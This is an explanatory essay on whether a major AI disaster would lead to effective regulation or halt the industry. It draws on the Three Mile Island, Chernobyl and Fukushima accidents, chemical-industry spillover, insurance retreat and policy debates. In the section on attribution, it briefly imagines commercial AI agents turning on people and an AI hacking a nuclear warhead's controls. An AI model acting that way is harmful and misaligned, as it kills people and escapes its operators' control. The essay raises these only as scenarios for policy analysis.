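# Would a major AI disaster bring effective regulation or shut developers down? The record of nuclear, chemical and aviation accidents

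## The question, the possible outcomes and the three reactor accidents

Large accidents have shaped the law on nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and many other dangerous technologies. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a large AI accident would do the same. Some expect a disaster, perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl, to finally push governments into strict regulation, while others think it would destroy public trust and stop the industry. Others doubt that much would change, or fear that governments would act fast on the wrong problem. Nobody can settle this by experiment, so most of the evidence has to come from the aftermath of accidents in other industries and from the smaller AI incidents of 2025 and 2026.

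The answer affects how strong the case is for regulating AI before a major accident. If good rules reliably follow a bad accident, a government that waits suffers the harm of one accident, which may be terrible, but it does get the rules. If the accident instead leads to a halt in AI development, no change, or bad rules, the government suffers the same harm without getting good rules, and the case for acting beforehand is stronger. People who would welcome a halt would weigh these outcomes differently. The comparison also assumes that the first disaster is small enough for people to be able to learn from it, which isn't true of the worst scenarios in the AI debate.

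### Warning shots and policy windows

Writers on AI risk often use the term *warning shot*, but with different meanings. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of cases from the history of technology, quotes a strict definition under which the event must itself be a global catastrophe and make people more worried about later, worse ones. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, applies the term to anything that makes extreme future risks vivid to policymakers and the public. By that looser definition, the discovery of the ozone hole was a warning shot, and the release of ChatGPT arguably was too. A workable definition between these two is an event that makes a larger future danger visible while there is still time to act on it, whether or not the event kills anyone.

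Political scientists study a related concept, the *focusing event*, which is a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the public agenda. Some events are both focusing events and warning shots, but others are only one. A plane crash can be a focusing event even if it is not a sign of anything worse than another crash. An alarming laboratory result that hurts nobody could be a warning shot without becoming front-page news.

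Much has to happen between a problem reaching the agenda and a law passing. The usual account of this process comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should address, often because of a shocking event or statistic. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals and argue over whether they are feasible and affordable, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream consists of public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a *policy window* opens, and for a short time large changes can pass that would have failed a year earlier. Even then, it takes people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs to push a proposal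 through.

The Option Space applies this to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. The sudden attention opened a window. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, the European Union amended its draft AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. But no binding international agreement followed, and the governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain issued only a non-binding declaration. Kingdon's scheme helps explain why a disaster alone might not be enough. A disaster creates a problem overnight and may well change the politics, but a workable proposal usually takes longer, and the window can close before one is ready.

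### What can follow a disaster

Advocates of AI safety usually hope that the outcome will be *effective regulation*. A rule is effective if a government or other authority adopts it, someone enforces it, and it lowers the risk it addresses. For example, a legislature might pass a law requiring *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to check whether their models would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The law would be adopted but not enforced if no agency had the staff to review the results, or if companies that skipped the checks faced no penalty. Even if it were enforced, it could do little to lower the risk, for instance if the checks missed the kinds of help that matter most.

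Lower risk is by far the hardest of these to establish. Catastrophes are rare with or without good rules, so ten years without one after a reform may be due to the reform or to luck. Near misses and smaller failures happen more often, so they are better evidence if people record them honestly.

A disaster can also lead to *shutdown*, the end of an activity, at one company, across one country's industry or worldwide. People who predict that a disaster would "kill AI" don't always make clear which they mean. If one developer went bankrupt, its rivals could hire its staff and buy its computers. If one country banned frontier training, developers elsewhere could continue. Only a worldwide halt would end the activity, and that would require many governments to act together, or investors and customers nearly everywhere to withdraw. Governments can order a shutdown at any of these levels, but lawsuits,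 insurers and lost customers can close a business without such an order.

Many predictions of a shutdown assume a *backlash*, meaning public and political hostility to a technology or its makers after people blame them for harm. A backlash may lead to a shutdown, but it may equally lead to strict rules or fade. The result depends largely on *attribution*, meaning whether the public and officials agree on what caused the disaster and who is responsible. Agreement could be difficult to reach with AI. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital network, people could blame the criminals, the hospital's old software, the model's developer, or whoever removed its safeguards.

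The other two possible outcomes are less hopeful. One is no lasting change, in which hearings, inquiries and promises come to nothing once attention moves on. The other is a *misdirected response*, which leaves the main risk in place or increases it. For example, after the hospital attack, a government might ban chatbots in schools but do nothing about the models that made the attack possible, or it might rush to build more powerful hacking systems of its own. Either response could be popular even though it would not lower the risk.

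These outcomes can occur together or in sequence. A company can fail while the rest of its industry gets better rules, and one country can close its industry while its neighbour reforms and a third does nothing. A hasty and misdirected law may later give way to a good one. How a disaster turned out therefore depends on which company or industry, which country and what period one looks at.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

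The best-known comparisons come from nuclear power. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) ranks nuclear events from 1 to 7, with levels 1 to 3 classed as "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 as "accidents". Each level is designed to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. The Hong Kong Observatory lists Three Mile Island at level 5 and both Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7.

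Three Mile Island is a power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down automatically, pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They had no gauge for the water level over the core and judged it from the level in a different vessel, the pressurizer, which looked high enough. Because the pressurizer seemed about to fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core came uncovered, overheated and partly melted.

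Very little radioactive material got out. The NRC puts the average extra dose for the roughly 2 million people in the surrounding area at about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural background radiation there gives 100 to 125 a year. The NRC reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public. The epidemiologist Steven Wing disagreed after re-evaluating cancer rates near the plant, but most studies have found no observable long-term effect. The accident was rated level 5 despite the small release. Severe damage to a reactor core is among the criteria for that level, according to *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, from India's nuclear regulator, AERB.

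The Chernobyl accident began during an engineering test. On 26 April 1986 the staff of the plant's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, were running it at low power with safety systems switched off. The reactor had design flaws, the operators had let it become unstable, and its power surged out of control. Steam explosions destroyed it, and the wreck gave off radioactive material for about ten days. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates that the release included about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and about 85 of caesium-137, which takes 30 years to do so. (One petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays per second.)

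Doctors can trace dozens of deaths to the Chernobyl accident. According to UNSCEAR's *Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011), two workers died in the immediate aftermath, and 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, which killed 28 of them. Children who drank milk containing radioactive iodine received large doses to the thyroid gland. By the time of UNSCEAR's review, doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or adolescents in 1986, and 15 of these had been fatal by 2005. Radiation probably caused a substantial share of the cases, though not all.

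Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll are projections. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the three worst-affected countries, concluded that up to 4,000 people might eventually die, a figure publicised in the World Health Organization's *Chernobyl* (2005). It covers about 600,000 people who received the higher doses (emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas). WHO's full report the next year allowed for up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths, a figure that also includes people from less contaminated districts, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. Earlier, well-publicised guesses had run to tens of thousands, and openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* called the "4,000" headline untrue.

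The range is so wide because cancers caused by radiation look the same as any others. About a quarter of those 600,000 people would die of cancer anyway, which is 150,000 deaths, and 4,000 more would raise the total by roughly 3%, an increase that is very hard to detect in health statistics. For the millions who received much smaller doses, most forecasters use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Under that model, a tiny risk can produce a large total if enough people are exposed. For example, an added risk of one in 100,000 across 500 million Europeans would mean 5,000 deaths, none of which anyone could identify. UNSCEAR declined to publish a total for people exposed to low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties", and the Chernobyl Forum (2005) warned that no one could reliably assess the number of fatal cancers with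 any precision. Several thousand deaths is a fair reading of the official projections, but no one will be able to verify it.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The three reactors then running shut down safely, and emergency diesel generators kept the cooling going. A large tsunami then flooded the generators and the seawater pumps, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. Without cooling, the reactors overheated, hydrogen explosions followed, and radioactive material escaped over several weeks, mostly in the first week. Based on the averages of published estimates in UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* (2020), Fukushima released about 10% as much iodine-131 and 20% as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl. Around four-fifths of the caesium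 released into the air fell on the North Pacific.

A chart from Japan's Ministry of the Environment lists total radioactive releases of 770 petabecquerels for Fukushima and 5,200 for Chernobyl, almost seven times as much. Both accidents are rated 7 on INES because the scale goes no higher.

Whether radiation from Fukushima has killed anyone is disputed. In 2018 the Japanese government recognised a plant worker's death from lung cancer as the result of his radiation exposure, as TIME reported in *Japan Acknowledges the First Radiation-Linked Death From the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. Conca (2018) argued in *No, The Cancer Death Was Probably Not From Fukushima* that the decision was about compensating a grieving family and that no evidence tied the cancer to the accident. UNSCEAR's chair reported no documented health effects among residents that were directly attributable to radiation (UN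 Information Service, 2021). AI Impacts cites a linear no-threshold estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths, which would probably be too few to detect.

The evacuation was far deadlier than the radiation. At the peak, about 160,000 people were living away from their homes. By February 2026, Fukushima Prefecture had counted 2,350 "disaster-related deaths", meaning deaths from injuries or illnesses that worsened under the strain of the disaster and of life as an evacuee. This number combines the effects of the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident, so it can't simply be attributed to the reactors. But Fukushima accounts for about three-fifths of the national total, which was 3,810 at the end of 2025, and the long nuclear evacuation is the likeliest reason. The true figure may well be higher, because local authorities investigate a death only if the family applies for condolence money. Jiji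 Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) explains that the application takes a great deal of paperwork and that Japan has no uniform criteria for deciding it.

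## The view that a disaster would force governments to regulate

### The "Chernobyl-scale" remark

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, often recounts a private conversation with the head of a leading AI company. The executive did not expect governments to intervene before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and he saw such a disaster as the best case. In his other scenario, governments stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows.

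Russell was telling this story by 4 December 2025, when it came up in The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), according to the summary in Spoken Goods' *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*. The same month, Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quoted a longer version, in which the executive calls the competition between companies an arms race that only government can stop. Russell told the story again in New Delhi in early 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes the fullest version, from a mid-2026 podcast.

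All of these accounts come from Russell, and his wording varies slightly between tellings. He won't name the executive, so nobody can ask the man what he meant. The story is decent evidence that at least one person running a major AI company thinks this way, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since the head of an AI company has no special insight into what legislatures do after disasters. The executive also has an interest in the conclusion, because it is harder to blame his company for staying in the race if only governments can stop it.

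Russell takes that excuse fairly seriously. He believes that the heads of all the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Gardels describes this as a prisoner's dilemma: everyone would gain if all the companies stopped, but each one loses by stopping alone. By Russell's account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, provided everyone else did.

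It isn't clear how large a disaster the executive meant. Russell gave Whitworth his own examples: a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications worldwide, a war or civil conflict set off by AI's influence on people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. He thinks each could kill thousands or millions of people and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. The low end is close to the official projections for Chernobyl, and the high end is hundreds of times worse.

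Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, makes the same comparison. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian, according to Landymore (2026), *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He was thinking of an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes a massive brownout (a drop in the grid's voltage) and takes down power grids or the world financial system for a long time. His interview with Kennedy (2026) later that month has the same warning in its headline, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

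Hinton made a weaker claim than the executive. He said that such an event "may be enough" to make people pay attention, and that it would make world leaders take notice, except Donald Trump. That exception is important because most of the leading developers are American. His forecast has a deadline, so readers can check it at the end of 2027.

### Russell's proposal to license AI first

News reports tend to merge the executive's opinion with Russell's. NDTV presents the need for a disaster as Russell's own view, and Gardels ends by hoping that Russell is wrong about it. Russell may well share the executive's pessimism about what governments will do, but he asks them to regulate before anything goes badly wrong. In the same conversation with NDTV, he urged them to recognise the risks early and to set an acceptable level for each kind of harm.

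Russell proposed basic safety requirements to a US Senate subcommittee and said that any system that violated them should come off the market (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Since then he has put more weight on what a company must show before release. When Handelsblatt (2026) asked which rules he would impose on companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans, he said they must prove their systems are safe and benefit people.

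A licensing scheme needs a test that an applicant can pass or fail, and Russell concedes that "safe" is hard to define for AI. He told Handelsblatt that the definition is fairly simple for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless someone intends it to. A general AI system has so many uses that nobody could list all the ways it might do harm. He therefore proposes "behavioural red lines", which are specific things that an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without human permission, passing itself off as a human, or advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons.

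Russell also holds that a rule is effective only if complying with it necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level. He thinks the people who drafted the EU's AI Act had no clear sense of this. His own red lines would need a good deal of work to meet the standard. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists registration, licensing and certification as ways to enforce red lines before a system goes into use, and suggests that a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its system is safe. It also reports that people have yet to agree on which red lines to adopt and how to define them, and that there are doubts about whether developers could comply and regulators could enforce them.

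In September 2026 Russell contrasted his proposal with one from Amodei, who had called on developers to "pace the frontier". Amodei compared this to Formula 1, where a safety car makes every driver slow down in dangerous conditions without stopping the race. Russell thought the comparison was wrong, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Guardian article. He said a new aircraft has to pass its tests and be certified by the government before it enters service, even if that takes more than a year. He found some common ground with Amodei, who also wrote that models above a certain capability level should need safety certificates.

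The two may disagree more about how much risk is acceptable. Russell would accept a risk of losing control of superintelligent AI of about one in 100 million per year. He says that some company heads put the risk at one in ten or one in five, and that the companies admit they don't yet know how to control such systems. A government that enforced his standard would therefore halt the most ambitious work until somebody learned how to control them, which might take decades. Russell does not regard this as a ban, since work could resume once developers proved their systems safe enough, but for a company waiting for a licence the effect might be much the same.

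### From visible harm to new rules

The executive gave little argument for this view, but it is easy to supply one. Legislators have little time and must weigh a danger that has never hurt anyone against dangers that have. After a disaster there are victims, pictures, and voters who want something done. In the case of AI, the blame would fall on a few rich and famous companies, which politicians could attack with little political risk. Rules would follow, as they did in the United States after several disasters involving medicines and aircraft.

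Governments have acted on AI without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so the claim that abstract risk doesn't move legislators is too strong. The European Union amended its draft AI Act in response to the release of ChatGPT. Bove counts both the EU and China among the powers that have taken a harder line on AI, while India and the United States have mostly taken a hands-off approach. Russell told Whitworth that companies in China have to submit their systems to rigorous government testing.

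There are exceptions in the United States too. On 10 September 2026 the congressman Ro Khanna responded to the resignation of a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, certification before release, compulsory insurance, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without a certificate. No disaster prompted these proposals, but they are one congressman's demands and not law. InternetUA reports that President Trump was dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe as "fake" that same month. A more defensible version of the claim is that strict, binding rules are unlikely without visible harm in a country whose government sees AI as a source of national strength.

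Visible harm may not be enough to make governments act. COVID-19 killed several million people and badly damaged the world economy, yet many people who follow the subject think that governments then did remarkably little to prevent the next pandemic. The writer David Chapman and others have concluded that an AI disaster would change just as little.

In reply to this, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that pandemics look like natural events, so the only failures to report are dull, institutional ones. A reactor accident gives the public, the press and politicians an industry to blame. Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, yet according to the post it allowed anti-nuclear activists to get nuclear power regulated so heavily that new American plants stopped making economic sense. This overstates the accident's effect,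 because the industry's troubles had begun earlier. The post expects that AI research would come close to a shutdown if the media could squarely blame one big AI laboratory for millions of deaths.

Several readers pointed out in the comments that the disputed origin of COVID-19 complicates this reply. Some experts think the virus passed to people from animals, and others suspect a laboratory accident in Wuhan, China. If it did come from a laboratory, the pandemic was a technological accident that killed millions of people, yet it brought no crackdown on the scale that the post predicts for AI. The post's explanation is that the virus did not come from American laboratories doing "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and that the public isn't aware enough to draw conclusions about such research in general.

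That explanation may be right, but then a human cause is not enough to produce a crackdown. People also have to agree on the cause fairly quickly and connect it to an industry that their own government can regulate. If the virus came from animals, the contrast between natural and man-made disasters still holds, but the years of argument about Wuhan show how long it can take to agree on a cause when the evidence is incomplete and a government has reasons to withhold it.

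Attribution could fail in the same way after an AI disaster. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI system that hacked the controls and others blaming human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there would be a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but the disaster would no longer be news and nobody would know which AI it was. The post's author had in mind a different disaster, in which everyone would know whose product was responsible. A large technology company would sell AI agents, customers would install them in infrastructure or military equipment, and a group of the agents would openly turn on people.

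Both stories are plausible, but they lead to opposite predictions. Hinton's brownout looks more like the first. Investigators would have to establish that AI played a decisive part in the attack, then whether a person had directed it, and then which company's model it was. That might take a week if the developer kept good records and cooperated, but it might never happen if the attackers had used a model that anyone can download and run privately.

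The commenters listed several other differences between pandemics and reactor accidents that could explain the different responses. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by regulating its own plants, but it can't keep out a virus that emerges elsewhere. Preparing for pandemics takes public money, whereas restricting an industry mostly means losing future growth, which voters don't notice. Anti-nuclear campaigners were also better organised than anyone lobbying for pandemic preparedness. AI shares features with both, since a government can restrict developers without spending much, as with nuclear power, but a model trained abroad can do harm at home, as a virus can. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the contrast in responses is due to having a culprit.

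### What moved the public after Three Mile Island

A research fellow who studied Three Mile Island for lessons about AI concluded that the size of the harm did not explain the size of the reaction, which casts some doubt on the executive's remark. American reactors had several accidents in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, some of them fatal, but none drew nearly as much attention as Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl, the strength of public reaction in European countries was unrelated to how badly the fallout had affected them.

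The fellow put more weight on what people already believed. Polls from the 1970s had found Americans sceptical of the nuclear industry and its regulators. The plant's owners made matters worse when one of their spokesmen said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown, and the NRC said soon afterwards that there was. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had also prepared the public, having opened less than two weeks before the accident. *Time* remarked that the plant spokesman's statements might have come from the film's script. Television gave the accident 40% of its evening news coverage in the first week, partly because there was little other news.

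Political allies helped to turn this alarm into policy. American opponents of nuclear power had allied with the environmental movement and the campaign against nuclear weapons, both of which were originally much larger. West German opponents eventually had the support of the Green Party. French opponents had no comparable coalition or party support, and they failed to stop new plants even though nuclear power was about as popular in France as in the other countries.

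If this is right, a fairly small AI accident where people already distrust the companies and campaigners have powerful allies could bring a stronger response than a much larger one where neither is true. But the evidence is thin. The fellow spent about 50 hours on the work, studied only one accident in any depth, and describes it as relatively weak support for general claims. One case isn't enough to separate the effects of distrust, a well-timed film and a week with little other news, which coincided in March 1979. The fellow also acknowledges that AI may turn out differently, because meltdowns are easier to picture than AI systems that pursue their own goals, American politics is more partisan now, and AI companies may have more influence than the nuclear industry had.

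Even a strong response may not produce good rules. The fellow thought that the official reforms after Three Mile Island did little to reduce the risk of another meltdown, because the NRC often lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed changing, and that INPO, the industry's own inspection body, did better. The LessWrong author is no more hopeful about legislators, and compares the likely response to an AI catastrophe with the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included new security agencies, much bigger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country". The fellow advised working out in advance which rules would lower the risk, since a legislature in a hurry is unlikely to do so.

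## The view that a disaster would cost developers public trust and stop the industry

Other people look at the same reactor accidents and expect a large AI disaster to stop the industry, or at least its growth. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, makes this case at length. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, published the full article in March 2025.

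In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants. By 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. The article also cites statistics that link Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to steep falls in reactor construction. AI had less public support to lose, since most Americans were already more concerned than excited about it when the article came out. CNAS feared that one large accident, perhaps a cyberattack or an engineered disease, would turn this concern into support for "overly burdensome regulation".

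To avoid that, CNAS wanted modest measures immediately. The Trump administration was reportedly planning to dismiss 500 people from the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, and CNAS asked it to keep that expertise. CNAS also asked the government to test the most advanced models in partnership with the companies, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agree in advance who would do what in a crisis. None of these measures would let officials block a model. CNAS hoped that officials who spotted dangers early could write narrow rules and would not resort to sweeping ones later.

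This is an argument for oversight that people who dislike regulation can accept, but the nuclear comparison partly undermines it. The American nuclear industry had a licensing regulator in 1979, with far more power than CNAS proposed for AI oversight, and it did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident or the backlash, which came even though the accident released very little radiation. If AI is that similar, light oversight would have to prevent fairly small accidents as well as large ones, and testing and incident reports probably can't do that alone. They may still be worth having, because they cost little.

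Some AI chief executives seem to share this fear. Tangermann, drawing on reporting by The Economist, writes in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* that they worry about a Chernobyl-style disaster that would turn the public against AI. The executive in Russell's story considered such a disaster the best case, but he may have expected much the same public reaction and thought the alternative was worse.

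### How one accident could stop an industry

An accident at one company can stop the others only if people hold the whole industry responsible. There is good evidence that investors in the American chemical industry do something like this. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied the "spillover" harm that one company's accidents did to other companies. According to *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, the Tuck School of Business's summary of the research, the share prices of companies with related operations fell after each accident, whoever was at fault. The spillover grew after a major crisis, the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and shrank once the industry had set up Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme.

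Barnett and King therefore treat an industry's reputation as a commons, which every company depends on and any one of them can damage. Spillover could well be larger in AI than in chemicals, because the leading developers train their models in similar ways, and few outsiders could explain why one company's model was safe if another's had just caused a disaster. But falling share prices only show that investors expected trouble for the other chemical companies, not that they expected the industry to stop.

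In this view, officials who promised safety would then lose their credibility. After a reversal like the one over a possible meltdown at Three Mile Island, people may disbelieve even accurate reassurances. An American administration whose president had called fears of an AI catastrophe "fake" would struggle to persuade anyone that the remaining models were safe. Just Security's article argues that an accident would also discredit the American approach to AI abroad and help the European Union and China promote theirs.

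Insurers and investors then withdraw. Insurers have begun to even without a disaster. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen, how large they could get, and what the customer is doing. Insurers don't know any of these well enough for generative AI. Many customers also rely on the same few models, so a single failure could bring thousands of claims at once.

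CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is in effect forbidden. It thinks a lack of insurance could, in the worst case, bring the AI boom to a "screeching halt". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about insurance when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The company said a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

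So far, though, developers have managed with very little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. A hospital or a small bank could hardly do the same, so if insurers withdrew, the main harm to developers would probably come from customers who stopped using their products.

Losing customers could be very dangerous for a company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds in hand at $131 billion. Customers can cut their use fairly quickly, but some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Failing to meet one obligation could also trigger defaults on others (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). An accident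 that frightened away a large share of business customers might therefore quickly ruin even a profitable developer. The whole industry would fail this way only if customers deserted every developer at about the same time.

In the last step, legislators write rules in anger that make new projects uneconomic. Delay alone can do this to a reactor, which takes years to build with borrowed money. A training run takes months, but a model soon loses value as better ones appear, so a developer that had to wait two years for a licence might end up with a product nobody wanted. But if all its competitors had to wait too, it could still sell the model and recover its costs. To stop new projects altogether, the rules would have to be very strict or hold back only some of the competitors. Unless the rules also covered models already in use, developers would keep selling those and train few new ones.

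### Why companies depend on their rivals' safety

If an accident at one company can hurt every company in the industry, each has a selfish reason to care how carefully the others work. In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as "hostages of one another". He wants them to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and he points to the nuclear industry as a model. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

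A shared interest may still be too weak to change what any one company does. Suppose an extra safety check costs a developer $1 billion in delays and lowers the chance of an industry-wide disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would cost each of five developers $50 billion. The check is worth $2.5 billion to the five together but only $500 million to the company that pays for it, so that company loses money by running it. If all five ran the check, each would pay $1 billion and gain about $2.5 billion, but each would do better still by skipping it while the other four paid.

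Competition adds to the problem, because a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. Bhardwaj also warns that rivals may take one company's recklessness as permission to be reckless too. Anthropic acknowledged some of this pressure in its share prospectus. According to Mills, the company said that its success depends largely on having the best models and that their abilities may grow faster than it can develop matching safety measures.

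Anthropic's public position on slowing down follows the same logic. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers around the world agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but won't act alone on the rest of Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier". In a November follow-up to its article, CNAS (2025) said that the private sector lacks the commercial incentives to manage AI's risks to the national interest, and that voluntary promises to share information would probably be inadequate as transparency became more expensive.

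A body like INPO could help by checking that every company does its share. It would be harder to set up for AI, since a group of American companies would have no authority over a developer in China or over someone who had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. Such a group might also protect the industry's reputation without doing much to reduce the danger. The chemical study found that Responsible Care reduced the damage to other companies' share prices, but a programme could do that by reassuring investors even if the plants were no safer.

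### A halt as a loss and as a goal

CNAS regards a halt as a loss. It expects that a stalled industry would delay medical discoveries and slow economic growth, and that China could overtake the United States in both the economic and military uses of AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want development of the most advanced AI to stop. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they think a smaller disaster might lead to a ban, and they cite the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them an excuse, although Iraq was largely uninvolved. Politicians who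 had prepared for the moment might likewise use an accident with a fairly simple AI system to get superintelligence banned.

That invasion is an odd model to choose, since many people regard it as a disastrous response to a real attack. But Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show how much the response to a disaster depends on what people in government already want. They advise against waiting for a catastrophe, because a clear warning may never come and may not have the desired effect if it does. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

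People who disagree about whether a halt would be good mostly disagree about what will happen if development continues. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone would give up a great deal of medical progress and economic growth to prevent it, while someone who thinks that very unlikely would see a halt mainly as a loss of those benefits. Past accidents are evidence about whether a disaster would stop AI development, but they can't settle whether stopping it would be good.

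A halt in the United States alone would satisfy neither side. CNAS would expect China to take the lead, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect someone elsewhere to build superintelligence. A public backlash is most likely to produce this kind of partial halt, because voters can pressure their own government but have little influence over others.

### Whether AI is too important to stop

The main objection to this view is that AI makes too much money and matters too much to governments for a disaster to stop it. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who co-founded CNAS, told US senators that stopping American AI progress is "impossible". She argued that the mathematics is available everywhere, many people have the necessary skills, and the commercial motives are very strong. She added that trying to stop it would be a mistake, because China could gain a much more powerful military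 if it moved ahead.

The sums involved are now large enough to support her point. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account. It told investors that AI will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A company selling shares has reason to make that claim, but officials who believe even part of it will be reluctant to close the industry. If insurers withdrew, a government could take their place. CSIS proposes preparing a federal scheme for catastrophic AI losses modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that limits what American nuclear operators have to pay after an accident.

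People who expect a halt can reply that nuclear power once looked indispensable too. After the 1973 oil crisis, France and Japan relied on it to reduce their need for imported oil. Yet Germany closed all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima, even though this made it more dependent on Russian fossil fuels, according to Just Security. The Price-Anderson Act dealt with the insurance problem but did nothing to maintain American public support for nuclear power.

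Germany's decision shows that a rich country may give up an important technology even when doing so somewhat weakens its own security. It is weaker evidence about a worldwide halt, or about AI in countries that see themselves as competing for military power. Germany could replace its reactors with coal and gas and had no reason to fear that French reactors would give France a military advantage, whereas a government that gave up frontier AI might find no substitute and would worry about what its rivals were doing. Distrust may also have less effect on AI. Germans could campaign against nuclear power without changing how they lived, but many people who distrust AI would have to give up a tool they use at work.

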